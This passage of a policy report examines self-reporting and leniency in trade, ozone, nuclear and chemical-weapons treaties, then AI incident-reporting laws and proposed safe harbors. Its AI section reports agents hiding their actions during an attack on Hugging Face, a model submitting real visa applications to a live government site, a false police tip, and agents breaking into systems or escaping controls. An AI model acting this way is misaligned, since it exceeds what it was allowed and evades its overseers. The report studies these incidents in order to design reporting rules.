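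### A notification window in a trade treaty

Governments have given one another amnesties too. The World Trade Organization's agreement on trade-related investment measures, in force since January 1995, bans rules such as a requirement that foreign-owned factories buy local parts. Many members already had such rules, and Article 5 gave them 90 days to report them. Developed countries could keep the reported rules for two years, developing countries for five and the least developed for seven. This is probably the closest treaty precedent for an amnesty on undeclared computing hardware at the start of an AI agreement.

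The article also barred governments from making a notified measure more restrictive during the phase-out, and it excluded measures introduced less than 180 days before the agreement took effect. Otherwise governments could have rushed to adopt unlawful rules to have them excused.

About two dozen governments, mostly in developing countries, used the window, and many of their notifications concerned car manufacturing. When the five years ran out, several asked for more time. In 2001 members extended the phase-out for a group that included Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico and Pakistan, in some cases to the end of 2003. The notification window did not reopen, so the extensions rewarded governments that had disclosed their measures, but members also learned that the end date was negotiable.

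Indonesia began a "national car" program in 1996, outside the amnesty window, with tax breaks that depended on local parts. In 1998 a WTO panel ruled against it after complaints from Japan, the European Communities and the United States. A government that loses such a case must change its rules but generally owes nothing for past violations, so the threat behind the amnesty was mild. Governments also had little to lose by notifying, because these measures were mostly in published laws and foreign carmakers knew about them. They would have had much more to lose by declaring something secret.

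### Making the last chance believable

New means of detection have the best evidence of any incentive that might bring people forward. German law had long let tax evaders avoid a fine by disclosing, with no deadline. In February 2010 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid €2.5 million for data on German-owned accounts in Switzerland. Langenmayr counts 28,329 disclosures that year, about 18,100 more than the average for the previous four years, although she had to extrapolate the earlier numbers from two states. The terms hadn't changed, so the increase must have come mainly from the fear of discovery.

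The German case also shows that confessions can surge without a deadline. A deadline has the narrower use of stopping people from waiting to see whether the new detection works. The American record suggests that governments find it hard to keep to one. American disclosures fell steeply after the program became open-ended in 2012, but the lack of a deadline may not be the reason, because the most frightened account holders had already come forward.

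If a government can't credibly promise never to repeat an amnesty, it can make the next one more expensive. Langenmayr recommends, in the World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015), that governments consider raising the fine for those who disclose when they expect detection to improve. The increase has to be large, because the taxpayer who could settle for $60,000 today would do better to wait unless next year's price were above $100,000. The IRS raised its penalty on hidden assets from 20% to 25%, which in the same example would raise the price only to about $75,000. Harsher penalties for those who never settle also help, but only once people believe they will be caught. The IRS had that advantage in 2009, because UBS was already under pressure to hand over its customers' names.

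## States that report their own treaty violations

When a bank confesses to American prosecutors, the government that sets its penalty can also enforce it. A state that breaks a treaty usually faces no prosecutor. Instead, the other members debate and vote on a response, which is mostly political: a public finding of fault, lost voting rights, limits on trade, or a report to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions.

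A state that confesses to a treaty violation can't know its penalty beforehand, because the members decide it after hearing the confession. No official can give it the kind of conditional leniency letter that a cartel applicant gets. Some of the members voting on the penalty are rivals that may gain from punishing it, and others are allies. Confessing can also expose military secrets. Unlike a company, which can't opt out of the law, a state can withdraw from most treaties, so a penalty worse than leaving won't deter it. Trade bans also hurt the countries that impose them, so a violator may doubt that those countries will follow through.

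### Admitting failure in advance under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 obliges its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1992 the members adopted a permanent procedure for dealing with those that fall short. Another member, the treaty's secretariat or the member concerned can raise a case. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) quotes the clause on self-reporting, which lets a member that can't fully comply "despite its best bona fide efforts" write to the secretariat and explain why. An Implementation Committee of ten member states studies the case and makes a recommendation, and the Meeting of the Parties, in which every member has a seat, decides. The agreed responses are assistance, cautions, and suspension of rights under the treaty, including trading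 rights.

The Montreal Protocol required industrialized members to stop nearly all production and use of the most harmful ozone-depleting chemicals by 1 January 1996. Russia warned in October 1994 that it would probably miss the deadline, and in May 1995 Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine joined it in a formal statement. Russia wanted up to five more years and planned to ask the Meeting of the Parties directly. According to *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor 1996), the request went instead to the Implementation Committee, which declared it a self-report. Russia had never called it that but accepted the description.

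The five countries reported violations that they expected but had not yet committed. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* noted that Russia had complied in 1995 but would probably not comply in 1996. Russia said it had complied so far only because its industry had collapsed. Some observers suspected that it was already in breach and was supplying an illegal trade in CFCs, but nobody could independently check its figures.

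Bulgaria and Poland expected smaller problems, and the Committee dealt with their cases quickly. Belarus and Ukraine, which made none of the chemicals, accepted a package that UNEP's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* describes as a phase-out schedule, close consultation and a limit on trade. Russia, a large producer, objected to the same terms.

Russia didn't get its grace period because nothing in the treaty allowed the members to extend one country's deadline. Instead, they noted that its phase-out would be gradual, which in practice meant tolerating several years of violation. They also recommended international aid. In return, Russia had to report every year on its progress and trade, and any unsettled question from the Committee could delay the aid. Russia could keep selling to industrialized members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the grouping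 of former Soviet republics, if it made sure that those buyers didn't resell. By implication, it could no longer sell to other industrialized members of the treaty.

Some of the countries judging Russia were developing countries that made CFCs and competed with it. Poorer countries could still legally use the chemicals, and these producers wanted to keep Russia out of that market. They pressed for a wider ban than the Committee had proposed and got a vaguer text. Russia protested that the members should have tried aid and cautions before restricting trade, and demanded a vote. The chair declared a consensus despite Russia's dissent. Russia had reported its violation in advance, and the trade restriction came a few weeks before it broke the rule.

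Russia still had good reason to stay in the treaty. If it left, it could have lost its trade with members, and it needed money to convert its factories. Victor writes that none of the countries' self-reports was "an entirely voluntary act". The Global Environment Facility, a fund that pays for environmental projects, wanted the Committee to approve each country's plan before the fund approved more money. Its first Russian grant was $8.6 million, for a project meant to remove about a tenth of the country's CFC use. Werksman judged that the investment would probably be worth more to Russia than the trade it lost. The other members also got Russia's baseline figures. Russia had ignored repeated requests for them and supplied them in full only when the Committee would not approve its plan without them.

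In UNEP's *Decision VIII/25*, the members found Russia in non-compliance for 1996 and noted its considerable progress. A World Bank progress report, *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project*, puts Russian use of ozone-depleting substances at 70,000 tonnes in 1990 and under 10,000 in 1998. The economic collapse accounts for much of that fall, so the figures don't show how much the bargain achieved.

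The Montreal rules therefore include a procedure for a country to report its own violation, but they don't promise any reward for using it. The members can offer the same aid, or impose the same restrictions, whoever raises the case. Russia did disclose its violation in advance, but the deadline was public, members have to report production and use every year, and Russia could hardly have hidden all of its many CFC factories.

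The procedure also suits governments that are trying to comply but can't. Victor found that nearly all the cases about phasing out chemicals, as opposed to missing data, reached the Committee because the country concerned had raised them. A government that lets its factories cheat has less reason to report itself, since it can't claim good faith and doesn't want outsiders visiting. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere noticed new emissions of one of the banned CFCs, which no government had reported, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

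### Three governments before the IAEA's Board

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check it. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, judges any failures to do so. Article XII.C of the agency's statute requires the Board to report any "non-compliance" it finds to the Security Council. The article includes no leniency for a state that reports itself. The Board can be lenient only in whether and when it uses the word "non-compliance", and in what else it says.

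Between 2003 and 2006 it used all of this scope, on three countries.

| | South Korea | Libya | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the facts came out | The government told the IAEA in August 2004 | The government renounced its program in December 2003, after secret talks and a seized shipment | An exiled opposition group revealed secret sites in August 2002 |
| What the Board decided | "Serious concern", with no finding of non-compliance (November 2004) | Non-compliance (March 2004) | Non-compliance (September 2005) |
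| What went to the Security Council | Nothing | A report "for information purposes only" | A full report (February 2006), followed by sanctions that December |

South Korea made its disclosure while submitting its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access and requires fuller reporting. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that South Korea signed the protocol in 1999, that it took effect in February 2004, and that the disclosure came on 23 August. Scientists had separated plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium with lasers in 2000, both in tiny amounts. China Daily (2004) observed that the disclosure contradicted Seoul's earlier denials. The government maintained that the scientists had acted without the knowledge of senior officials. According to the Arms Control Association,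 South Korea had run a nuclear weapons program in the 1970s and dropped it under American pressure.

South Korea's disclosure of its nuclear experiments was not entirely spontaneous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea*, people familiar with the investigation said that South Korean researchers had tried to block inspections and cover up the evidence before admitting to the experiments. The government had also agreed to a protocol that made discovery more likely, and it disclosed the experiments when the first paperwork was due. Similarly, American account holders came forward in 2009 when they expected UBS to hand over their names.

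In a statement published in IAEA (2004), the Board's chair called South Korea's failure to report "of serious concern", but concluded that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. Both mitigating points would have applied even if inspectors had discovered the experiments themselves. The Board also welcomed South Korea's corrective actions. The Irish Times' *UN rebukes South Korea for atomic work* noted that the statement did not mention a referral to the Security Council.

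Libya had bought centrifuge equipment for enriching uranium, and plans for a nuclear warhead, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In March 2003, as Britain and the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Libya approached them about giving up its weapons programmes. That October the two governments had a ship stopped that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya publicly renounced the programmes in December and then let inspectors go wherever they asked. On 10 March 2004 the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Libya's past failures were non-compliance under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute. In the same resolution, circulated in UN Security Council (2004), the Board commended Libya and asked the agency's head to report the case to the Security Council for information only. The Council took note of the resolution in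 April, in its *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2004), and imposed no penalties. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions that year, which was a larger reward than the lenient treatment by the Board and the Council, and which no treaty provided for.

In October 2003, more than a year after its nuclear activities were exposed, Iran also gave the IAEA what was meant to be a full account of them, but it left out its work on advanced centrifuges. According to the Arms Control Association, an Iranian official told the Board that technical staff had thought the pledge covered only the less advanced type. On 13 March 2004 the Board "deplored" the omission and put off any action by the Security Council until June at the earliest, RFE/RL (2004) reported.

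In the same week, the Board found Libya, which had confessed, in non-compliance but made no such finding against Iran, which others had exposed. Days earlier, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had called both countries long-term violators, according to RFE/RL. The most likely explanation is that the finding had a different use for each country. It closed Libya's case, since the Board had already made clear that no punishment would follow. Against Iran, it was a threat that would lose its force once carried out. European governments were negotiating with Iran over its enrichment program and wanted to keep referral as an option.

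Critics accused the IAEA of favoritism. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that South Korea had enriched uranium to as much as 77%, and that ElBaradei's report did not address the obvious question of whether the work had a military purpose. Article XII.C sets no minimum quantity, so the Board could have found non-compliance. The comparison with Iran weakens the charge, because South Korea's experiments were laboratory-scale, while Iran was building a plant for tens of thousands of centrifuges. Still, China Daily reported that Seoul appeared to have some American support, and it is hard to believe that a country hostile to Washington would have received only a chair's statement.

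Iran's later record shows that exposure can have much worse consequences for a state than for a company. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States also bombed them. Inspectors have had no access to the key sites since. In June 2026 the Board demanded "complete information on nuclear material inventories", by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, according to Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026). In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 in favor, with China, Russia and Niger against, and the United States was among the sponsors, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*.

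An accurate list of where Iran keeps its enriched uranium could be used to plan attacks, and one of the countries asking for it has already bombed the sites. A promise not to impose sanctions doesn't reduce that risk. Iran may have other reasons for silence, such as wanting to keep the option of building a weapon, but the risk of attack would make even a government with nothing more to hide hesitate to disclose the locations.

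### Chemical weapons declarations and their corrections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives each state that joins 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it holds. The state must then destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Convention's rules protect every state that joins from being penalized for having had them. This serves the same purpose as leniency, much as the WTO's notification window did for unlawful investment rules, although a state that kept a stockpile before joining broke no rule of the Convention.

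India is the best evidence that states will report themselves when the penalties are low. It had long denied having chemical weapons, but in 1997 it declared about 1,000 tonnes of them. No inspector had found them, and no one was threatening to attack India. India may have worried about the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which let any member demand a search of another at short notice, but it also had little to lose by declaring the weapons.

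The rules are less clear about a state that declares some of its weapons and hides the rest. Libya joined in January 2004, as part of the same renunciation, and declared nearly 25 tonnes of mustard agent, several thousand empty bombs and its production plants, according to OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons*. On 1 November 2011, twelve days after the death of Muammar Gaddafi, the country's ruler, the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more chemical weapons (OPCW, 2011). IDSA's *2011 Libyan Disclosures* describes several hundred shells filled with mustard agent at two sites that Gaddafi's government had never declared.

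The OPCW treated Libya's disclosure as a correction. Inspectors checked the new material in January 2012, and the OPCW said Libya's next step was to submit "a detailed plan and completion date" for destroying it. Nobody proposed punishing the new government for what the old one had hidden.

The discovery also damages the reputation of the 2003 confession. The Board commended Libya, and the United States lifted sanctions, while Gaddafi was still hiding chemical weapons that OPCW inspectors did not find in seven years. A cartel member that made a similarly incomplete confession would risk losing its immunity, but Libya had already received its reward, and Gaddafi was dead by the time the weapons became known.

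Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a chemical attack near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government declared weapons at 26 locations, then amended its declaration more than a dozen times, generally after inspectors asked about an inconsistency. Like Libya's, these amendments were formally corrections, but they told inspectors little they hadn't already found out. The OPCW says it has reason to believe there are about 100 more sites, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's right to vote, both for using chemical weapons and for failing to clear up its declaration. They had tolerated the false declaration for more than seven years and probably would have continued to if Syria had stopped using the weapons.

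After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government behaved much as Libya's had. In May 2026 inspectors with access to undeclared sites found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Syria arrested 18 people suspected of working on the program, including former generals (JNS, *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). It later destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Its emergencies minister told the OPCW's members that by November the government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents (Asharq Al-Awsat, *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد*, 2026).

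These two governments had almost nothing to lose by confessing, because they were exposing their enemies and hoped to gain foreign help and recognition. Under the confession rule, their exposure cost was zero or less. Other confessors also had somebody else to blame. Seoul blamed its scientists, and Moscow blamed the collapse of the Soviet Union. Libya's 2003 confession is the main exception, since Gaddafi had run the program himself.

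### Whether these cases show that leniency works between states

South Korea and Libya disclosed their violations and were treated leniently, while Iran and Assad's Syria did not and suffered for it. This contrast is limited evidence for offering leniency, because an offer works only if it brings in a confession that would not otherwise have come, and in most of these cases there was no offer. The Board decided how to treat South Korea three months after the disclosure. Russia asked for more time without knowing what response it would get, and was unhappy with the one it received. Libya did negotiate its reward in advance, but it did so secretly with two governments, and the deal covered only its own case.

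Something other than leniency also explains nearly every confession.

| Case | What else had changed |
|---|---|
| Russia and its neighbors, 1995 | A public deadline, and aid that depended on an approved plan |
| South Korea, 2004 | Stronger inspection rights, and inspectors already asking questions |
| Libya, 2003 | The invasion of Iraq, a seized shipment, and the prospect of sanctions relief |
| Syria, 2013 | A threat of air strikes |
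| Libya, 2011, and Syria from 2024 | A new government |

This fits what happened with cartels and foreign bank accounts, where confessions rose when violators became more afraid of discovery. Gentler treatment may also have encouraged states to confess. Libya's leaders, for example, had been under sanctions for years and would probably not have given up their program just to be punished for it. But half a dozen cases, each with a different cause, are too few and too different to separate the effect of leniency from that of fear of discovery. Nor can anyone count the states that broke these treaties without confessing or being caught.

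The alliances make it harder still for other governments to learn from these cases. Suppose a state would lose 100 from a full referral to the Security Council, 10 from a mild rebuke, and another 20 from exposure in either case. A state with powerful friends expects a 90% chance of getting only the rebuke if it confesses, so it would lose 39 on average by confessing. A state with powerful enemies expects a 30% chance, so it would lose 93. If both would lose the full 120 when caught, the state with powerful friends should confess once it thinks its chance of discovery is above about a third. The state with powerful enemies should wait until the chance is above three-quarters, when it may be too late for anyone to call the confession voluntary.

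If the friendly state's allies would protect it just as well after inspectors caught it, it would lose at most 39 by staying silent and gain nothing by confessing. Leniency encourages a state to confess only if the members treat it better than they would if someone else reported it. The South Korean case shows only how the Board treated a state that reported itself, and nobody knows what the Board would have done if inspectors had found the lasers first.

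A rewarded state can't be sure that the reward will last. Unlike a company that reports a cartel, it also has to consider the risk of a later military attack. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. NATO was responding to his attacks on his own people, not to his old weapons programs. North Korea's foreign ministry nevertheless said during the intervention that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave it defenseless.

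## Legal protection for AI developers that report incidents

A government can tell other governments about an AI accident only if it knows about the accident, and the facts usually come from a private company. That company first considers its own country's law when deciding whether to report. As of late 2026, a developer that reports an incident faces a real risk of lawsuits and gets almost no legal credit in return.

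### What the reporting laws demand and what they credit

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the most capable models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

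Most of the incidents that California's AI safety law requires developers to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* omits the exception for deception and describes the law as requiring reports only in cases of physical harm.

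California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below this threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Nobody was hurt, so only the exception for deception could have applied. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack and tried to hide their actions, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Whether the exception covers this depends on whether the agents were hiding from OpenAI or only from their target, and on how much the attack raised the risk of a catastrophe, which the officials evidently thought was too little.

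New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state promises a smaller fine to a developer that reports its own violation.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a leniency rule, but only for some companies. Article 99 covers fines on, for example, a firm that sells software for screening job applicants. When a national authority sets such a fine, it must consider how it learned of the infringement, particularly whether the company reported it. The article doesn't specify a percentage reduction, so the firm can't calculate its discount in advance, whereas an exporter can roughly estimate one from OFAC's table.

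Article 101 instead covers fines for developers of general-purpose models, the large models on which other products run. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to impose these fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the developer has made, including in codes of practice, but Article 101 does not list self-notification as a factor.

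A developer might still get some credit indirectly. Companies with the most capable models have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and the EU's code of practice for these models sets deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If a signatory meets the deadline, the Commission can count that in its favor as a commitment kept. But this rewards a company for reporting an incident on time, and offers nothing specific to a company that admits it broke the Act.

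The size of the fines matters more than the lack of discounts for self-reporting. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion has an AI agent that causes $10 million of damage to another company, and the law requires a report. If the developer reports, it pays the damages, but if it stays silent and someone finds out, it also pays a fine for not reporting. The table uses the largest possible fine and ignores lost customers and legal fees.

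| Law | Largest fine for silence | Chance of discovery above which reporting costs less |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | 91% |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 77% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $600 million | 1.6% |

On these figures, the state fines hardly affect a developer's decision whether to report. The European fine could be decisive, but only if the developer believes the Commission would impose close to the maximum. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but the breach had become so public that this is weak evidence of whether developers would report a less public incident.

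### Anthropic's reports and the October warning

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed several things its models had done in testing that nobody had told them to do. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on the State Department's live site. It submitted 20 visa applications this way in May and August, all incomplete, and the department processed none. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide that hadn't happened.

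Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government but still drew a public rebuke. The White House had just set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. According to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the task force said that notifying the authorities and repairing the harm were not optional and that it would not tolerate late reports. Clayton demanded immediate and full transparency from Anthropic. The statement did not specify any penalty.

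The Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Nearly all the delay came before Anthropic knew, so rewarding prompt reporting or penalizing late reporting could have shortened only the last week or two. To shorten the rest, a developer has to search its own logs for incidents it would rather not find. Environmental regulators faced the same problem with self-audits.

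The task force's "must" was also not based on any rule. IBTimes UK reported that by mid-November the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting requirement. The statement may still have made lawyers nervous, because a company that already had a duty to disclose can lose its credit under the Justice Department's 2026 policy, though probably only if it owed the disclosure to that department.

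On 16 October three federal bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The National Security Agency's announcement presents them as advice to organizations (NSA 2026). The practices define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The practices also define near misses and set up channels for reporting both to the agencies. They therefore cover the visa applications, the Hugging Face breach and much else that California's law leaves out.

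They also ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, analyze root causes and write after-action reports. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Voluntary guidance can't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over such documents. A developer that follows the advice carefully therefore creates more evidence that could be used against it than a careless competitor does.

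Meanwhile, other parts of the government were increasing the legal risk that this evidence posed to developers. On 30 September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026). Two weeks later, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the administration had also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

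### Who the November advice protects

On 12 November the task force appeared to change its position, advising federal agencies to be more lenient about liability for cybersecurity incidents. News reports disagreed about whom the advice was meant to help.

Al-Shorouk, an Egyptian newspaper citing a Bloomberg story based on an unnamed official, reported that the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Agencies were to limit companies' liability for the next 12 months, possibly longer, because the agencies' old standards for taking action might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing information. If so, the administration was giving AI developers something like a temporary safe harbor.

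Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* quotes the advice, which encourages regulators not to act against companies whose defenses AI has overwhelmed. It refers to these targets of attacks as "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". In CNA's account of the meeting, officials likewise discussed legal relief for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, and treated reporting standards for AI developers as a separate subject.

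The relief was almost certainly meant for companies under attack, because the wording of the advice is better evidence than an unnamed official's summary. The two accounts may also overlap, since Hugging Face was both an AI company and a victim. It could have benefited from the relief if the attack had exposed a weakness in its own security, but OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, could not have.

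Even for victims, the relief is modest. It is only advice, which an agency can decline, and it covers only enforcement by regulators. If an AI agent steals a bank's customer records, the bank's regulator may hold off on enforcement for a year, but the customers can still sue.

Victims of cyber incidents already had more legal protection for reporting them than AI developers had. Under a 2022 law on critical infrastructure, companies in 16 sectors will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, probably from early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). In return, Congress barred courts from admitting these reports as evidence and regulators from basing enforcement on information they have only because of a report.

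| | A company that an AI agent attacked | The developer of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Federal duty to report | Yes in critical sectors, once the rule takes effect | None, despite the October warning |
| Can a plaintiff use the report in court? | Not if the company filed it under the 2022 law | Yes, in general |
| November advice to regulators | Hold back for 12 months | Not covered |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the federal law that provides the safe harbor for defensive monitoring, also protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats, but only for sharing it. If a developer shares the technique its agent used to break out, it can't be sued for doing so, but the company whose servers the agent entered can still sue over the break-in. The law is also unreliable. The law firm Goodwin (2026) noted in April that it had repeatedly lapsed and come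 back under temporary extensions.

Little had come of the November advice by early December. On 3 December the task force and the AI companies set deadlines for meeting the goals of the White House accord, which six companies had signed in September. The deadline for hiring outside safety auditors is the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by company boards. It neither requires companies to report incidents nor protects them if they do. The task force must also report to the president within 120 days of its creation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That makes the report due in early February 2027.

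### How aviation protects people who report

Many proposals for AI incident reporting draw on aviation, where pilots have reported their own mistakes for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

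The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the FAA handed the reports over to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names before analyzing the reports and sharing the lessons. The system, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

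Suppose a pilot climbs 400 feet above the altitude that a controller assigned. The pilot sends NASA a report, and NASA returns a stamped slip that proves the date. The FAA can't use the report to open a case. If it learns of the mistake some other way, perhaps from the controller, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but the pilot produces the slip and the FAA waives the fine or suspension. The waiver has conditions:

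- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the past five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days.

This program is popular because filing a report doesn't expose the pilot, whereas a cartel member applying for leniency has to weigh the reduced penalty against the consequences of exposing itself. A pilot's report takes a few minutes and protects the pilot if the FAA finds the violation independently, so even a pilot who puts the chance of discovery at 1% has a reason to file.

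In exchange, the FAA gives up knowing who was responsible. This arrangement works well for learning about problems such as confusing charts, but badly when someone has to act at once. An authority that hears of an escaped AI agent needs to know whose agent it is and which systems it has reached.

Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous, because only six companies signed the White House accord, while the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots. NASA can remove the names from a report about flying at the wrong altitude so that nothing identifies the pilot, but a report that several hundred agents had attacked an AI platform would identify the developer to anyone who reads the news. Anonymous reports could still work for near misses that left no trace outside the company, especially if an intermediary held them and published only the common patterns.

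Europe's system relies less on anonymity. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report dangerous events within 72 hours, and their employers then have another 72 hours to pass the reports on. Governments may not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they learn of only through a report. The protection doesn't cover willful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, subject to the same exceptions.

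The European regulation shows that a government can both require a report and protect it, whereas American prosecutors tend to withhold credit for compulsory reports. Aviation authorities protect compulsory reports because they want them to be full and honest, and a duty alone leads people to report only the minimum.

But both systems mainly protect individuals. Applied to AI, they would protect the engineer who noticed the agent's strange network traffic but not the company that developed the agent. The FAA's separate program for companies is a closer parallel. An airline that discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it immediately and fixes the cause usually avoids a fine.

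That program also had a well-known failure. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 jets. It should have grounded the jets until it had inspected them, but it flew them on about 1,450 more flights, with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor. Six of the jets turned out to have cracks. After two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. The disclosure was genuine, but an official who was used to receiving disclosures had stopped checking what the airline did next.

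### Safe harbors proposed for AI

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports. Several of its six other recommendations would make silence riskier, including reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, rules on what data developers must preserve, and independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. The economics of leniency favors this combination, because a developer that expects its victims not to notice an incident has little reason to use even a generous safe harbor. Some organizations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into during tests never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

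GovAI would also extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. A developer that reports on time has obeyed the reporting rule, so it needs no relief from that rule's penalty. It does need limits on how the rest of the report can be used, such as evidence that it had ignored an earlier warning. A safe harbor for mandatory reports would therefore resemble the 2022 law's limits on using reports as evidence more than a reduced fine.

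A pilot among so few companies could not show statistically whether protection works. It could still show whether developers report incidents before outsiders find them, which they sometimes did not do in 2026.

Another approach bases protection on precautions instead of reports. At a discussion covered in Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026), Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official, proposed that software makers should be liable for bad outcomes if they skip certain basic steps, such as using the latest secure version of open-source code, but not if they take them. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist on the same panel, thought this would be harder than it sounds because AI changes the threats that the precautions have to address. A list written before the Hugging Face breach might not have included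 watching for hundreds of agents working together.

Instead of relying on a fixed list, the law could protect developers that pass an outside audit. Auditors can adjust to new threats faster than a legislature can, and the accord's signatories are hiring them anyway. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, PYMNTS notes, so a court or a victim would have trouble telling whether a developer deserved protection. And unless the safe harbor also requires incident reports, a developer that has passed its audit gains no further protection by disclosing an incident.

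### Whether protection shields negligence

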